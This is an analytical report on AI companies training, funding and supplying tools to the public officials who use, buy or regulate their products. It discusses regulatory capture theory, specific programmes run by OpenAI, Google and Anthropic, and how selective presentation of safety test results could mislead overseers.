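# When AI companies train the officials who will oversee them

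## What counts as a company training its own overseers, and why do governments accept it?

In June 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, held a training session in Brussels for people who work on European Union policy. According to the programme (OpenAI, 2026), the session covered everyday work with ChatGPT and Codex, an AI agent that users can delegate tasks to. The programme listed about two hours of teaching and questions, followed by a reception.

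AI companies now teach public servants, lend staff to ministries and agencies, and supply tests and templates that officials use to judge AI systems. Some of the people they help also write the rules for these companies, buy from them, or investigate them when something goes wrong. The worry is that officials who learn about AI from its makers will adopt the makers' views on which dangers to plan for, which to leave aside, and what a good safety test looks like. That could be true of only a few officials, so it matters which officials are being taught and what they are learning.

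An overseer is an official who regulates, inspects, tests, audits or makes laws about AI companies or the government's own use of their products. Company training is teaching that a company gives, writes or pays for, for officials who oversee the company or buy from it. It still counts if the money goes through a university or charity. Use training shows officials how to work with AI tools, as the Brussels session did. Oversight training shows them how to test, investigate, regulate or audit AI systems and the companies that make them. Most company training is use training, and most of the people who take it will never regulate anyone.

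### Courses, secondments and toolkits

AI companies help officials through courses, secondments and toolkits. Courses include workshops, webinars and online lessons. In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while staying on another's payroll, as when an AI company's engineer spends a year in a ministry. Toolkits are ready-made templates, checklists, test suites or software that officials use to buy, assess or audit AI.

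Courses, secondments and toolkits differ in how they bring the company's judgement into an official's work. After a course, the official goes back to colleagues who may disagree with the teacher. A secondee stays for months and can sit in the meetings where decisions take shape. A toolkit doesn't require anyone to be persuaded, because an official who runs a company's test suite and copies out the score has adopted the company's choice of what to measure, whatever they think of the company. Evidence about one channel therefore transfers poorly to another. For example, evidence that a year-long secondee swayed an agency is only weak evidence about the effect of a two-hour class.

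### The same lesson in four jobs

Suppose a company engineer explains to a room of officials how the firm tests its chatbot for false and dangerous answers before release. One listener is a caseworker who uses the chatbot to draft letters. She learns what to double-check, and if the engineer was too optimistic, the result is some bad letters. That harm is real, but it doesn't weaken oversight, because she has no power over the company.

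A procurement officer's position is different, because a buyer decides which product the government gets and on what terms. The engineer's account of testing can become the specification that every vendor competes to meet. Buyers have reason to want such an account. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for the US Congress, describes in its audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) how officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set effective criteria for choosing between vendors because they had too little technical expertise. At another agency, a vendor added a chatbot to maintenance software although the agency had not required one.

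When a company trains rule-makers (legislators, advisers and agency officials who draft regulation), the lesson bears on what the law should require of every company. The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that dominant technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. A legislator who has heard only one firm describe its tests can easily take them for the natural standard.

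The connection is most direct for an inspector or tester, who has to decide whether the company has done enough. The company's engineer is explaining what a good test looks like to the person who will judge the result. Something close to this happened on 18 May 2026, when OpenAI presented its privacy programme to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS invited all its staff, including senior management, and half of the workshop was a technical session on Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI released to find and redact personal information (EDPS, 2026). It was the fourth in a series of workshops with large technology companies. An authority that has to judge such tools needs to know how they work. The published minutes list what OpenAI presented but don't include the staff's views on it.

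One person can hold several of these roles. A parliamentary adviser who learned in June to draft briefings with ChatGPT is a user and may also work on AI law. The EU as a whole has certainly been both pupil and overseer. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It sent those makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and its rival Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The officials who asked those questions need not be the people who attended the Brussels session, and learning to draft briefings is very different from learning to investigate an incident.

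### What regulatory capture means

The danger people fear is usually called regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as industry influence on policymakers that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. A bad rule that officials devised without any company's help is therefore an ordinary policy failure, and a good rule doesn't count as capture just because a company argued for it. The bad outcome can lie in what a policy contains, how an agency enforces it, or how the government sets up and funds the agency. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not regard US policy on general-purpose AI as a case of capture.

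This test requires evidence of a bad policy, so the Brussels session alone is not capture. A course that left every official who took it fonder of the company would not be capture either without that evidence.

Older definitions use a different standard. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. They seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler's industries want regulation that hurts others, but with AI there is also a fear that companies will secure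 rules too weak to protect anyone, or no rules at all.

*Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic literature by Dal Bó (2006), gives a narrow and a very wide definition of capture. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. In the wide sense, which Dickinson quotes, capture is any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This is too wide for judging training, because a course would count as capture if it altered a single decision, for better or worse, and teaching is meant to affect what people do.

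Carpenter and Moss (2014) use one of the stricter definitions of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulation must turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their definition covers the weakening of rules, which they call corrosive capture, as well as Stigler's barriers to entry. They accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but defend it because, they argue, observers diagnose capture far too often.

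Whether a definition requires intent matters for training, because a company can teach in good faith and still leave inspectors unaware of a hazard it overlooked itself. The two-part definition, as worded, covers that case, although Wei and colleagues elsewhere write of companies seeking the outcome. Carpenter and Moss clearly exclude that case. The two-part wording suits company training better, because a firm's intentions are rarely visible in a syllabus.

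A company can intend to win officials over to its view without being corrupt. It may do so openly and lawfully, and believe the public will be better off. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that capture often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and firms, above all in technical fields, where regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also traces capture to gaps in expertise, as well as to people moving between government and industry jobs and to the power to set the agenda. Officials may not notice capture, especially cultural capture, in which shared identity, status or relationships lead them to see matters as the industry does. They may also miss information capture, in which companies control or swamp the information that officials depend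 on.

### Why governments say yes

Governments are short of people who understand AI. Officials at all five US agencies that GAO examined reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and staff on one cybersecurity purchase blamed delays on the shortage. GAO chose two of the agencies, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, for their relatively mature AI purchasing, so although the five are not a random sample, less experienced agencies are unlikely to be better off. Meanwhile, federal use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and staff need training. The maker of a tool is the obvious candidate to teach them how to use it.

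Governments struggle to hire AI experts because private employers pay more. Dickinson cites an earlier GAO report, from 2025, that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and pay too low to recruit and keep them. Ball adds that government hiring is slow, though he concedes that the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have by most accounts recruited able people despite these obstacles. Dickinson argues against writing new laws for new technologies, and Ball argues against a central government regulator for AI. Recruitment problems support both arguments, so Ball's concession carries more weight.

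Better pay would not close the whole gap. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford researchers whom GAO cites, and the companies hold both the systems and the data on how people use them. Dickinson points out that even an official with the right technical training does not know how a system behaves in use, or how a firm weighs one goal against another. That knowledge is hard to transfer from the firm to the state, and an agency that refused all contact with companies would have to regulate without much of it.

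Regulators have also had trouble getting access to the models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how, in May 2026, the Commission depended on OpenAI's offer to let it examine a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not given it access to the Mythos model. Since 2 August the EU has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, but it also needs people who know what to look for. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

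OpenAI's Academy events are also free, and the company encourages attendees to run a small workshop in their own offices with the same slides. An office that would otherwise have to buy a course or go without has little reason to refuse. Officials can use what they learn right away, while a slant in the teaching, if there is one, may take years to show.

### From attendance to harm

The help can do damage even when governments have good reasons to accept it. Showing that it does requires evidence that officials took the training (or worked with the secondee, or used the toolkit), that their beliefs changed, that their decisions changed as a result, and that the public was left worse off.

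Exposure is the easiest link to document, using attendance figures and course materials, but a headcount is useful only if it separates officials who use AI from those who oversee it. Twenty inspectors who learn from a company how to run a safety test matter more here than thousands of civil servants who learn to summarise documents with AI.

To show that a course changed officials' beliefs, a researcher would have to question them before and after it, and preferably compare them with similar officials who did not take it. Feedback forms are not enough, because people can enjoy a class and believe none of it. The change can also be healthy. For example, an official who learns how often chatbots invent sources may trust them less.

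Effects on officials' decisions are even harder to show. The evidence would be contracts, draft rules, inspection reports or choices of test that differ from those of comparable officials who had no help from the company. An official may leave with a warmer view of a company and still fine it because the law requires it. A toolkit can affect decisions without changing officials' beliefs, since the company's choices go straight into the assessment.

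People can easily accept a plausible story in place of missing evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission regulating the railroads would grow more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only the prediction of one observer who may have had a stake in the outcome.

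Showing harm, the last link, requires a view of what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss ask scholars to state that view openly enough that others can prove it wrong. There is little agreement on it for AI, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Harm also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence has made regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Company training could work the same way. An inspector who has learned a company's slanted account of its safety tests may still catch more problems than an inspector who has never seen such an account, but fewer than one who learned the same material from someone with no commercial interest in it.

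## What do AI companies now teach officials, and on what scale?

The Government AI Campus is a free online school that Google helps fund. Half a million public servants had trained there by May 2026, according to Apolitical (2026), the company that runs the school. Most of them took the same introductory course, and most will never regulate an AI company.

The sessions that reach overseers are smaller, and their organisers publish much less about them. The people OpenAI trained in 2026 included state legislators and people who work on EU policy. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to bodies that oversee how governments use AI for national security. This count covers only programmes that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic run or help pay for. It excludes Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, so the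 true total may be much larger.

### Google's money and other people's courses

Apolitical opened the Campus in July 2023 with money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation. It later announced another Google.org grant for five more courses, briefings for senior decision-makers, translation into ten languages, and new tools and frameworks for governments. Apolitical and its academic partners write the courses, but the Campus counts as company training because Google helps fund it. Google's policy staff also take an interest in it. When Apolitical published its results in July 2025, it quoted a Google vice-president for government affairs and public policy (Apolitical, 2025).

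Apolitical now describes the 500,000 as trained but doesn't define the word, so it is hard to tell how much training the figure represents. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) gave a total of 100,000 for the first two years, which included every visitor who used the site's tools or content. About 62,000 people had enrolled in a course.

Much of the growth came from a few governments. Rwanda made the introductory course compulsory for its whole public service, and nearly 200,000 people have completed it, at least 76 percent of them frontline workers. Another 100,000 took it through iGOT Karmayogi, the Indian government's learning platform for civil servants. Rwanda and India account for about three in five of the Campus's trainees. The United Arab Emirates also requires the course for more than 54,000 federal employees, and half of those enrolled finished within two months.

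Google.org works through other organisations in the United States as well. In 2024 it announced $10 million for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, and $5 million for InnovateUS, which trains state and local staff (Dahut, 2024, *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce*). Karen Dahut, who runs Google Public Sector, the division that sells to government, announced the grants at the division's annual summit.

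The Partnership's money was for a new Center for Federal AI, with a leadership programme and internships. Since 2019, the Partnership had already trained 550 of the most senior career federal officials, with support from Google.org and others. That number is far smaller than Apolitical's, but those officials oversee hundreds of thousands of employees, and some probably have a say over contracts or enforcement. InnovateUS had reached 40,000 learners and planned to reach more than 100,000 with the new grant. It writes its own AI lessons, and its learners also get access to Google's own courses, the Google Career Certificates.

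In Britain, Google made its offer directly to the government. Google Cloud's *New Google Partnership Will Help Rid Taxpayer of ‘Ball and Chain’ Legacy* (2025) set a target to train up to 100,000 civil servants in technology and AI by 2030. The UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* omitted "up to" from its headline.

The Stack, a technology news site, looked into the promise and found few concrete plans so far. Google would tailor some content on Skills Boost, its existing free online platform. The courses would be optional for civil servants, and nobody had agreed to any in-person classes. Three weeks later, the responsible department told Parliament that it had not yet agreed with Google how to deliver the training. It expected Google to follow the government's AI playbook, which covers bias and human oversight, according to the answer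 in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

The British partnership came with no contract for Google, but a government spokesperson told The Stack that the company gained "a visible position in the public sector market" in return for providing training, technical expertise and help with replacing old systems. Google had little of that market before. Under one government purchasing framework, G-Cloud 13, it had won £1 million of work, while Amazon had won £365 million.

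### OpenAI's own classroom

OpenAI teaches officials under its own name through the OpenAI Academy. Its online community for American public servants, OpenAI's *Government (United States)*, has 2,130 members. In September 2026 the Academy gave them guides to using ChatGPT for routine work, such as an Army mechanic's job records, a transport unit's motor-pool paperwork, and supply soldiers' records of food, fuel and water. The basic course, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Government 101*, includes a prompt for a plain-language guide to the benefits of a new assistance programme.

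That course had about 6,400 views and its sequel about 3,200, according to *ChatGPT for Government 101 Resource Guide* (Petzold and Sperry, 2025), the page that collects the course's prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that more than one million government employees already have access to ChatGPT through the company's agreements. Agencies may run their own classes, and a whole room of people can watch on one view. Even so, far more officials seem to have ChatGPT than have taken OpenAI's public lessons on it.

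On 7 January 2026 the Academy gave a bipartisan group of Mississippi legislators hands-on training in the state Capitol. The session covered how AI already affects agencies and businesses and how to use it responsibly, according to Future Caucus (2026), a network of young lawmakers. Two days later, senior congressional staff in Washington had an hour-long briefing on ChatGPT. The Congressional Management Foundation's *CMF/OpenAI ChatGPT Senior Staff Briefing* (2026) invited chiefs of staff and directors to learn which tasks ChatGPT does well and how to set rules for their teams. Everyone invited to either session was an overseer or worked for one, but the topics announced for the congressional briefing all concerned office work.

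Teaching an office to set its own rules for using AI, such as what staff may paste into a chatbot and which answers they must check, falls somewhere between use training and oversight training. State of Georgia's *Role Based Training* advertises an OpenAI workshop of this kind for the state's IT and security staff. It covers data protection, access controls and governance for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The same staff may also have to advise on whether the state should use the product at all, and a workshop on deploying it is a poor place to raise that question.

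The Brussels session in June used some of the same material. OpenAI's page for the EU attendees still had a line inviting them to help shape future resources for "congressional staff across the country", which suggests the company adapted an American course.

### Lessons that come with a discount

OpenAI's largest commitment to train American officials is part of a sales agreement. Under a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, OpenAI waived its licence fee of $15 per user per month and halved its usage charges from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. It extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million. The deal also includes webinars, help with getting started, guidance for buyers and an expanded Government Academy. Government cyber defenders get training in Daybreak Blue,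 OpenAI's service for defensive security work.

These agencies pay no licence fee, so OpenAI earns money from them only when their staff use its products. The training therefore serves a commercial purpose, even if every lesson is accurate, because officials who learn to do more with ChatGPT bring in more revenue. OpenAI also promised usage estimates and spending controls, which help buyers keep the bill down. OpenAI (2026) explained the deal in a webinar called "What Government Leaders Need to Know". One of the two speakers was its head of government go-to-market, a sales role.

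Anthropic has a similar arrangement with California. State agencies can buy its assistant, Claude, at half price and get free workforce training and advice from Anthropic's developers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). Cities and counties also get the same price and free training, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026).

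California also regulates Anthropic. The governor's announcement of the deal mentions Senate Bill 53, the transparency law he signed the year before for developers of the most advanced AI models. The law directs those developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also uses Claude to find and repair flaws in state software. There is no sign that the staff who would handle such reports have taken Anthropic's training, and the state says Claude is for drafting, summarising and other routine work. California has also developed more than 20 AI courses of its own for state workers.

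In August 2025, the federal government announced a deal with Anthropic that let all three branches, including Congress and the courts, use Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). In Britain, Anthropic engineers work beside civil servants at the Government Digital Service to build expertise in AI and AI safety, an arrangement closer to a staff placement than a course.

iGOT Karmayogi, India's public training platform for government employees, already carries Apolitical's Google-funded course. In October 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Karmayogi Bharat, the government-owned non-profit that runs the platform, to add OpenAI Academy resources as well. Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026) puts the potential audience at 17 million government employees.

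The programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Who pays | Who writes it | Who attends | Compulsory? | Published measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Campus (Apolitical) | Google.org, Rockefeller Foundation | Apolitical with academics and officials | 500,000 public servants in 163 countries | In Rwanda and the UAE | Numbers trained; confidence, effectiveness and relevance, as learners report them |
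| Partnership for Public Service (Dahut) | Google.org and others | The Partnership | Federal staff, from interns to executives | Not stated | Numbers trained |
| InnovateUS (Dahut) | Google.org and others | InnovateUS, plus Google's certificates | State and local staff | Not stated | Numbers trained |
| UK civil service pledge (The Stack) | Google | Google | Target of up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030 | No | Numbers trained |
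| Academy courses for US government staff (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2,130 community members | No | None stated |
| Sessions for Mississippi legislators (Future Caucus) and congressional staff (Congressional Management Foundation) | Not stated | OpenAI, with the hosts | Legislators; senior aides | No | None stated |
| Brussels session (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI | People who work on EU policy | No | None stated |
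| OneGov agreement (OpenAI) | OpenAI, alongside paid usage | OpenAI | Open to a workforce of about 23 million | No | None stated |
| iGOT Karmayogi agreement (Rediff) | Not stated | OpenAI | Indian central and state staff | Not stated | None stated |
| California agreement (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom) | Anthropic, alongside half-price sales | Anthropic | State and local staff | Not stated | None stated |
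| National security oversight offer (OpenAI) | OpenAI, up to $5 million | OpenAI | Oversight bodies, none yet named | No | Whether reviewers do their jobs better and the public has more reason for trust |

### Five million dollars for the overseers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI offered to train the bodies that check what governments do in the name of national security, such as parliamentary intelligence committees and inspectors general. This is the clearest case of an AI company proposing to train its own overseers. These bodies do much of their work in secret, and the public relies on them because it cannot see the evidence itself.

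Agencies are beginning to use AI to process work much faster than a person can read it, while the teams that review the agencies are small and, in OpenAI's phrase, use "paper-era methods". If an agency makes thousands of decisions a day with AI, a committee that pulls a few dozen files by hand could easily miss a pattern of errors. OpenAI concludes that oversight bodies should use AI too.

Over the following year, OpenAI plans to provide the $5 million, work with officials to find places where AI tools or technical support could make oversight more effective, and consult civil society groups and technical experts. It also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the records behind a decision an agency made with AI, including the system's inputs and outputs and the other software the AI used. OpenAI's announcement does not list recipients or break the money down between training, support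 and credits for the company's own products.

OpenAI says the money is for "responsible adoption and evaluation of AI tools". Adoption means training people to use the tools, such as teaching a committee clerk to summarise testimony with ChatGPT. Evaluation could mean either judging a tool before the oversight body adopts it or testing the systems that the intelligence agencies rely on. The experiments with decision records are much closer to oversight work, and they make this offer unusual among company programmes.

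They also show the conflict of interest. OpenAI supplies AI for national security, so reviewers could end up using its tools to examine a decision an agency made with its model. If the decision was wrong, the cause might be a careless instruction from an official, bad data from the agency or a fault in the model. A record of inputs and outputs would help a reviewer find the careless instruction. To find a fault in the model, the reviewer might need to know how it behaved in thousands of other cases and what OpenAI knew about its weaknesses.

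OpenAI has offered the oversight bodies some protection against interference. They would keep control of their evidence and findings, the authorised institutions would still decide what is lawful, and the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". If OpenAI keeps to these terms, it should have no way to steer a particular investigation or read its results. Reviewers could still pick up the company's view of what to investigate from the lessons and the design of the tools.

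OpenAI's announcement says AI may act on outdated context, badly configured objectives or mistaken assumptions, and OpenAI wants public bodies to watch how governments use the technology. For scrutiny of OpenAI itself, the announcement describes the company's own reviews under its Preparedness Framework, an internal set of rules for testing and releasing advanced models, but doesn't mention outside inspection. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI warns that putting powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power. That danger is real and serious, but reviewers who learned only this account would look for misconduct by the government using the AI before misconduct by the company that made it.

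The $5 million is modest compared with the $1 billion commitment OpenAI described in September, which covers subsidised access, training and other support for cyber defenders around the world. There are far more cyber defenders than intelligence overseers, so the difference is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A share of the $5 million could still pay for more AI training than a small committee with no technical staff has ever had.

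OpenAI says it will judge the initiative by whether reviewers can better meet their obligations and whether the public has stronger reasons to trust that government systems are "being used as intended". The first part is a better test than a satisfaction survey because it concerns the reviewers' work. The second part is an awkward test because a committee that did its job well might discover widespread misuse, which would give the public good reason to trust the government less, at least until somebody fixed the problem. OpenAI has not said how it will measure either part or whether anyone outside the company will check the result.

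### How much of the teaching is about oversight?

OpenAI published the prompts from its Brussels session. There are thirteen, counting each instruction separately, including three successive versions of the first. Attendees could ask ChatGPT or Codex to pitch a workforce policy, analyse EU infrastructure spending, prepare a briefing on space policy, summarise a policy paper, or build a dashboard of investment funding. None of the prompts concerns the risks of AI, the law on AI, or how to test or audit an AI system.

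A few prompts involve scrutiny or caution. One asks for oversight questions that a member of the European Parliament could ask about infrastructure spending. The dashboard instructions require clear labels on hypothetical estimates. Another prompt asks ChatGPT for a bibliography with a "trust score" for each source, which encourages officials to think about reliability but relies on ChatGPT to both find and grade the sources. Still, the written material that attendees could share with colleagues was entirely about using ChatGPT. The speakers may have said more about errors during the class, though two hours on office work couldn't cover everything.

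Apolitical's courses cover more ground. In July 2025 the Campus had four, and the table shows which subjects appear in Apolitical's descriptions of them.

| Course | Who wrote or reviewed it | Using AI | Risks or ethics | Regulation | Testing or auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government | Officials and academics; Keegan McBride, formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
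| AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | Stanford Online supplied content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Leadership in Government | T. Alexander Puutio; Leonardo Quattrucci of Sciences Po reviewed it | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI and the Future of Healthcare Systems | SDA Bocconi School of Management | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four courses cover the use of AI, three cover its risks or ethics, and two cover regulation. None lists testing or auditing as a subject, but the descriptions are short, so a course could include a lesson on audits that its description doesn't mention. The descriptions also don't show which risks come first or how much time each one gets. Apolitical planned a course on AI and procurement, which would reach people who judge AI products before the government buys them.

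Outside academics wrote or reviewed all four courses, which counts against the idea that Google dictated the lessons. None of the nine recent event speakers whom Apolitical lists came from Google. They included a former US federal chief information officer and a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act. Governments can also change the material, as Brazil's national school of public administration is doing with the courses it hosts. Some of the teaching even conflicts with a vendor's interests. Meera Alshamsi, a data specialist in the UAE government, said the lesson that stayed with her was to start with a problem and only then look for a tool.

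Independent authors are a real safeguard against false or one-sided lessons, but they have less influence over which courses exist. A funder can pay for five courses on adopting AI and none on investigating it, without editing any of them. Nothing suggests that Google.org refused to fund an audit course, and Apolitical may have offered what its members wanted.

Sign-ups for Apolitical's online events fit that explanation. Between 2024 and 2025, 2,757 people registered to learn how to use AI tools in government work, 2,408 to learn how AI could speed up their work and 2,011 to learn how to write prompts. Another 845 signed up for lessons from around the world on regulating AI, 636 for open data and 473 for guarding democracy in the age of AI. The three topics on practical use drew about 79 percent of registrations across the six. Apolitical doesn't say how many events it held on each topic,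 so some of the difference may come from holding more events on some topics than others.

Most trainees, such as the 150,000 frontline workers in Rwanda, do not need to learn how to audit AI models, so the shortage of such lessons on a mass platform is not evidence of bias. The shortage seems more concerning in sessions for people who make or shape policy. EU policy staff got prompts for office work, and congressional aides got efficiency tips and advice on office rules. They may learn about regulation elsewhere, but these sessions gave them more practice with a company's product than with questions to ask the company.

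Apolitical's own writing also favours adoption. *The Government AI Campus in Action* begins by warning that governments which are not ready for AI will "miss a generational prosperity opportunity". It later warns that officials who use AI without training or guidance are more likely to use it badly or unsafely. Both warnings may be right, but they are about slow governments and untrained staff, and neither mentions that the product itself might be unsafe. The report is promotional, and the courses may have a different emphasis.

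Some of Apolitical's work is entering official standards. Its AI Readiness Check, a six-minute self-assessment, had received nearly 9,000 submissions by May 2026. The World Bank and the European Commission are working on a digital skills framework for Romania's civil servants, and the Bank is using the check's statements about what officials should be able to do. If those statements put more weight on using AI than on questioning it, Romania could adopt the same priorities without anyone there taking a Google-funded course.

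### What counts as success

Apolitical publishes more about results than OpenAI or Anthropic does, but most of its measures are self-reported. In its 2026 figures, 75 percent of public servants on the Campus reported more confidence in using AI tools. Of more than 10,000 responses, 84 percent agreed that the Campus had made them more effective at their jobs, and 87 percent agreed that the training was relevant to their daily work. Even if each response came from a different person, only about one in fifty people trained responded, and satisfied learners may have been more likely to do so.

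Confidence is an especially doubtful goal for an overseer. Apolitical found that confident officials use AI more often and identify more valuable uses for it, although people who already use AI a lot would naturally feel more confident. More confidence probably helps a clerk who has been afraid to open the program. But an inspector might do better to leave a course less sure of AI, having learned how a test can miss a dangerous fault, and that would lower the course's score on Apolitical's scale.

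A more useful question in the readiness check is whether respondents are familiar with ethical frameworks for safe AI. In June 2025 only 32 percent said they were. Asking officials this before and after a course would at least test whether they had learned something about risk. A practical exercise would be a better test, such as giving them a vendor's safety claims and seeing which weaknesses they find.

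Apolitical's evidence that courses change people's views consists mainly of individual stories. Edward Kipkalya, who works for a leadership foundation in Kenya, took one of the courses and then ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom arrived afraid that AI would take their jobs. Apolitical says 40 percent left seeing AI as a way to create jobs and improve services, and Kipkalya says at least half changed their perspective, but neither explains how they counted. Murat Soncul, then head of privacy at a UK government digital office, responded more cautiously. He said the Campus had shown him that he had a "healthy balance of being excited but mindful and cautious", and had made him think about ethical issues. His job was also much closer to overseeing AI than most Campus learners' jobs will ever be.

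## How could free training change an official's judgement without a bribe?

In traditional theories of regulatory capture, an official bends a rule out of self-interest, in return for money, funding for her agency or the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. A free course offers little of that, but there are at least six other ways it could affect how an official judges the company that gave it. All six could operate in the same classroom, but they lead to different predictions, so a government could find out which ones it needs to worry about.

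### Depending on the company for facts

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency comes to rely on the industries it regulates. Suppose the agency has to limit pollution from a type of factory. The factories' owners know how the equipment runs and which fixes have already failed. The agency goes to them for help, partly because a company could later use its technical knowledge to attack the rule in court. The industry explains the problem in what Wagner calls tutorials, and the agency drafts its rule with that explanation in mind. The public can comment only after the agency has made many of the basic choices.

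One company spent about nine months turning its own design and operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, which it gave to the EPA before the agency had really started work. "It had a tremendous impact," a company official said later. Wagner also cites a preliminary study of the EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Between the proposal and the final rule, it made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. Both examples involve actual regulatory decisions, but the figures don't show that the early contacts caused the changes, and some of the weakening may have corrected mistakes.

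Wagner uses the term "information capture" mainly for cases where an agency receives so much technical detail that it exhausts the staff and drives out groups with less money. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. A two-hour class is unlikely to overwhelm anyone, so the tutorials are a closer parallel to company training.

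If officials' views change because they depend on the company that trains them, its course should have less effect on officials who have another source of expertise, such as a testing laboratory inside their own agency. If those officials' views shift as much as the views of officials with no other source, dependence is probably not the reason.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. AI companies therefore do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with evidence, at least in formal comments. But a company can explain unpublished test results in a meeting without citing sources, and the comments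 would not show this.

Wagner also accepts that information capture is less likely when a rule attracts wide public attention, because more groups take part. AI attracts plenty of attention, but few people are likely to follow an argument about how many times to repeat a safety test.

### True lessons, chosen by the teacher

A company can also mislead an official without telling her anything false. Suppose she has to judge whether a new AI system is safe. A safe system passes 90 percent of tests and an unsafe one passes 60 percent, and she starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be either. At a training session, the company's engineer shows her five test results, all passes.

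A safe system is 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, because 0.9 divided by 0.6 is 1.5. If the engineer drew the five tests at random and they are independent, she can multiply her odds by 1.5 for each pass. Five passes move her odds in favour of safety from even to about 7.6 to 1, so she should now be about 88 percent confident that the system is safe.

But suppose the engineer ran twenty tests and picked five passes to fill a slide. An unsafe system would pass about twelve of the twenty, and it has a 99.97 percent chance of passing at least five. The engineer could have filled the slide whether or not the system was safe, so the five passes are almost no evidence that it is safe. If the official doesn't know about the other fifteen tests, she will leave 88 percent confident that the system is safe, when she should be about 50 percent confident.

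The missing results matter so much because a failure is more informative than a pass. An unsafe system fails 40 percent of tests and a safe one 10 percent, so each failure is four times as likely to come from an unsafe system, and one failure outweighs three passes. If the overseer had seen all twenty results and eight were failures, the odds would be about 500 to 1 that the system was unsafe. If only two were failures, she could be 99 percent confident that it was safe.

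An engineer with an hour to teach may pick only examples that work, without meaning to mislead anyone, because the failures are confusing or confidential. A whole syllabus can be skewed in the same way if every lesson is accurate but none covers the product's weaknesses. Wei and colleagues use the term "information management" for the practice of selectively sharing, withholding or distorting what companies tell policymakers. It came up in 9 of their 17 interviews with AI policy experts.

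### What a sceptic should make of silence

Economists have a good argument that selective teaching shouldn't work. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller who can prove its claims may have to reveal even unflattering facts. Suppose every company has run twenty tests, everyone knows it, and publishing the results costs nothing. A company with twenty passes will publish them all. Buyers then know that any silent company has at most nineteen, so a company with nineteen has a reason to publish too, to avoid being grouped with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to a company with eighteen, and so on down, until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical listener can therefore treat silence as a sign of bad results.

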